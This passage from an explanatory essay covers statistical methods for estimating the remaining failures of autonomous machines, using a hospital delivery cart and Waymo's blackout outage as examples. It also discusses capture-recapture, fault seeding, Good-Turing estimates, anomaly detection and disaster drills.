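The fourth assumption is almost certainly false for hazards. Suppose the cart has 100 possible failures, of which 40 are easy to think of and 60 are hard. The first team finds 24 easy ones and 6 hard ones, for a total of 30. The second finds 20 easy ones and 5 hard ones, for a total of 25. If chance alone decides which easy and which hard failures each team finds, the teams will have, on average, 12 easy failures and half a hard one in common. The formula then gives 30 × 25 ÷ 12.5 = 60 failures instead of 100. The estimate is too low because both teams found many of the obvious failures, which increased the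 overlap.

A complete blind spot shared by both teams is worse. Suppose only a night porter could know about another 50 failures, and neither team includes a night porter. Both lists stay the same, so the estimate stays at 60.

Studies that count patients have the same problem. *Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan* explains that the estimate is too low if people on one list are more likely to be on the other, and too high if they are less likely. A hospital that gives its two teams different starting points so that together they find more failures may therefore get an estimate that is too high. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because checking whether two are independent requires a third.

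The formula's estimate also depends on whether partial matches count. For the two lists from the London warfarin clinic, it ranges from about 150 to about 260 risks.

Engineers can also estimate how many faults are left by planting some of their own. Suppose they hide 20 faults in the cart's software, and testers who don't know where these are find 15 of them, along with 30 real ones. If the testers also found 75% of the real faults, there were 30 ÷ 0.75 = 40 in total, and 10 are left. With only 20 planted faults, chance alone could put the real total anywhere from about 33 to 59.

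This method assumes that planted and real faults are equally hard to find. If real faults are only half as likely to be found, the testers found 37.5% of them, so there are 80 in total and 50 remain.

### Estimating the chance of meeting a new one

Once a machine is in use, even on trial, its incidents contain a clue about what is still to come. Suppose the hospital has recorded 200 incidents and sorted them into types, and 12 types have occurred exactly once. The chance that the next incident will be of a new type is then about

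types seen once ÷ all incidents = 12 ÷ 200 = 6%

This is because, if one of the 200 incidents were removed at random, there would be a 12 in 200 chance that it was the only one of its type. It would then be new to anyone who had seen only the other 199. The statistician I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied it to fuzzers, which test software with huge numbers of generated inputs. He treated each kind of program behaviour as a species and each input as an animal that an ecologist happens to catch. He ran a fuzzer on six programs for a total of 8.2 months and found the estimates reasonably accurate. A tester can therefore stop once the estimated chance that the next input reveals something new is low enough. But the estimate applies only to the fuzzer's inputs, and people use software quite differently.

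Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas therefore apply the estimate to people's encounters with defects. They call it an upper bound because it is slightly too high on average, but it can be too low in individual cases. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects, 25 encounters gave an average estimate of 29.3%, compared with a true average of 27.7%, but the estimate was at or above the true value in only 53% of runs. A hospital that needs a safe upper limit would have to add a margin.

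The data also have to record every encounter. If nurses report strange incidents but stop reporting familiar ones, too many types will appear only once, and the estimate will be too high. Related incidents can distort the estimate too. When several cars drive into the same roadworks, as Waymo's did on the freeways, they are closer to one incident than to several. The calculation also ignores severity, so a new type of collision counts the same as a new type of harmless noise.

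Fixing a defect can make the estimate out of date. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas compare a defect to a closed door with other defects behind it, and show that users can't encounter the hidden ones until the first is fixed. Suppose 5% of the cart's trips end at a lift it can't enter. After the designers fix this, those trips will continue to a ward the cart has never visited, and the 6% doesn't cover what happens there.

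The last calculation is for a machine that has not failed at all. If each trip has a chance p of failure, the chance of n trips without one is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives, for large n,

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

So after 1,000 trips without a failure, the hospital can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3 in 1,000. To lower that limit to about 1 in 1,000, it needs 3,000 trips without a failure. These limits hold only if the trips are independent and resemble the cart's future work, and the software stays the same.

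The blackout shows how badly the independence assumption can fail. Suppose Waymo's cars had crossed 3,000 dark signals in earlier, smaller outages without getting stuck. The calculation would put the rate of getting stuck at no more than 1 in 1,000, or about seven cars in 7,000 crossings. But on December 20 the crossings all depended on the same remote workers, so when one car had to wait, others were likely to wait too. More crossings with help readily available would not have shown what happens when cars have to wait for it.

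### When to stop testing

Developers of self-driving cars face the same question, and Zhao and colleagues argue that these developers have no good rule for when to stop testing scenarios. A developer might divide driving into 100 kinds of scenario, test them all, and report 100% coverage, but that figure doesn't measure how often the car will crash. Zhao and colleagues would stop when the remaining risk is low enough for whoever has to accept it, which requires estimating that risk.

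The number of faults found is a poor guide to that risk. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation, on average. One fault that causes a failure every five years produces as many failures as a thousand of these, so a team skilled at inventing strange scenarios could repair hundreds of faults and hardly improve the car's safety.

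Zhao and colleagues use a simple model to show that testing chosen scenarios is not always better than testing ordinary driving, even though most ordinary driving is uneventful. Suppose a car has one fault, which occurs in only one of 100 kinds of scenario, and the developer has time for 1,000 tests. Dividing them equally gives each kind ten tests. If the dangerous kind makes up 0.1% of real driving, equal division is better, because 1,000 randomly chosen scenarios would include that kind only about once. Random selection is better if the dangerous kind makes up 20% of driving, since it would then appear in about 200 of the tests.

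The model assumes that engineers fully repair a fault as soon as they find it, which Waymo's repeated trouble with freeway closures makes doubtful. The model's main lesson should still hold, because the best mix of tests depends on how often each kind of scenario occurs.

Those frequencies also allow a developer to turn scenario tests into an estimate of risk:

overall failure rate = sum of (share of trips × failure rate) over all kinds of trip

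Suppose 99.9% of the cart's trips are ordinary and 1 in 10,000 of those fails, while 0.1% take place during a power cut and 1 in 10 of those fails. Each kind of trip then adds about one failure per 10,000 trips overall, so power cuts cause about half the failures. The hospital can measure the failure rate during power cuts by switching off the power on an empty ward. The share of trips that take place during a power cut is harder to estimate, and it will change with the weather and the state of the wiring. Zhao and colleagues raise this problem for cars, whose surroundings change with every new road and set of roadworks. They also say that testing alone cannot show that a car is as reliable as it needs to be.

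### Noticing a surprise while it happens

If some failures will always remain, the machine should at least notice when it meets something new. Banerjee and Gupta (2026), in *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems*, study cases in which every sensor reading looks normal but the relation between the readings has changed. For example, when the cart's wheels slip on a wet floor, the wheel sensors record two metres of travel while the laser scanner measures one, though either reading would look normal alone.

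Their program, SPIE-AD, works out equations that describe how a machine's readings normally affect one another, and raises an alarm when the equations change. It did better than existing detectors on eight new tests of this kind and six sets of real-world data. The existing detectors did much worse on the new tests when the researchers removed two kinds of unfair help: using the correct answers to turn misses into hits, and setting the alarm threshold on the test data. With both kinds of help, even programs that had learned nothing could match the best published results.

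A summary of *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems* on the website Paper Notes gives scores for six of the new tests. SPIE-AD scored between 91 and 97 out of 100 on four simulated problems, but only about 70 on two sets of real recordings, one from a blocked drug-delivery tube and one from epileptic seizures. The score combines precision and recall, and if the two are equal, a score of 70 means the program misses three in ten events and three in ten of its alarms are false.

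The definition is also narrow. A therapy dog in the corridor would change the camera images themselves, so it needs a different kind of detector. *A Unified Benchmark for Out of Distribution Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) compares detectors of unfamiliar conditions for self-driving cars, because earlier studies had tested only a few types under limited conditions.

False alarms are a bigger problem in service than these scores suggest, because real surprises are rare. Suppose the hospital's carts make 1,000 trips a week and one of them meets something new. A detector that catches 90% of surprises and raises a false alarm on 2% of ordinary trips will produce about 20 false alarms for each real one. If every alarm calls a porter, the porters will soon respond more slowly. A more sensitive detector calls them even more often, so a cautious design can overload the people it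 relies on.

During the blackout, a better detector in each car might have helped very little, because the cars had already recognised the dark signals and many were requesting help. The total number of requests was unusual, but no single car could detect that. A simple counter in the control room could, and Waymo's new alert works roughly this way.

### Rehearsing the response

A system's response to surprise is part of its design, so it can fail like any other part. A cart that stops and asks for help could block a patient's bed on its way to surgery, or 50 carts could ask the same porter. Designers can find these failures only by testing the response on surprising events, which the search techniques supply. Marron and colleagues present these techniques as a complement to their design principles, but the two depend on each other more than that suggests.

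Koopman told Axios that Waymo should hold mock disaster drills at its test sites and invite city officials. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he says regulators should require proof that the cars will handle an earthquake properly. Waymo could run a drill without predicting the damage in detail, by closing half the roads, cutting the mobile signal, keeping most of the remote staff busy, and seeing where the cars end up.

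People who favour general responses can fairly object that engineers will tune the response to the events in the drills. The hospital can partly prevent this by showing the cart's designers only half of the surprises that the search has found and saving the rest for the drills. Somebody still imagined these events, so success would not prove that the cart can handle everything. But if the cart handles the designers' half well and the hidden half badly, the designers have written 20 special cases instead of a general response.

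The search also shows where a general response needs an exception. The factory exercise showed that stopping can be dangerous when something heavy is approaching. The designers could have the cart pull over to the wall whenever it can't interpret a situation, then test whether it blocks a fire exit there.

To test for the queue, the hospital needs several carts and very few staff. It could run ten carts on an empty floor, switch off the lifts and the wireless network, and record how long each cart waits and what it blocks. It should run at least one drill at two in the morning, when the fire doors are open and a single porter has to answer every call.
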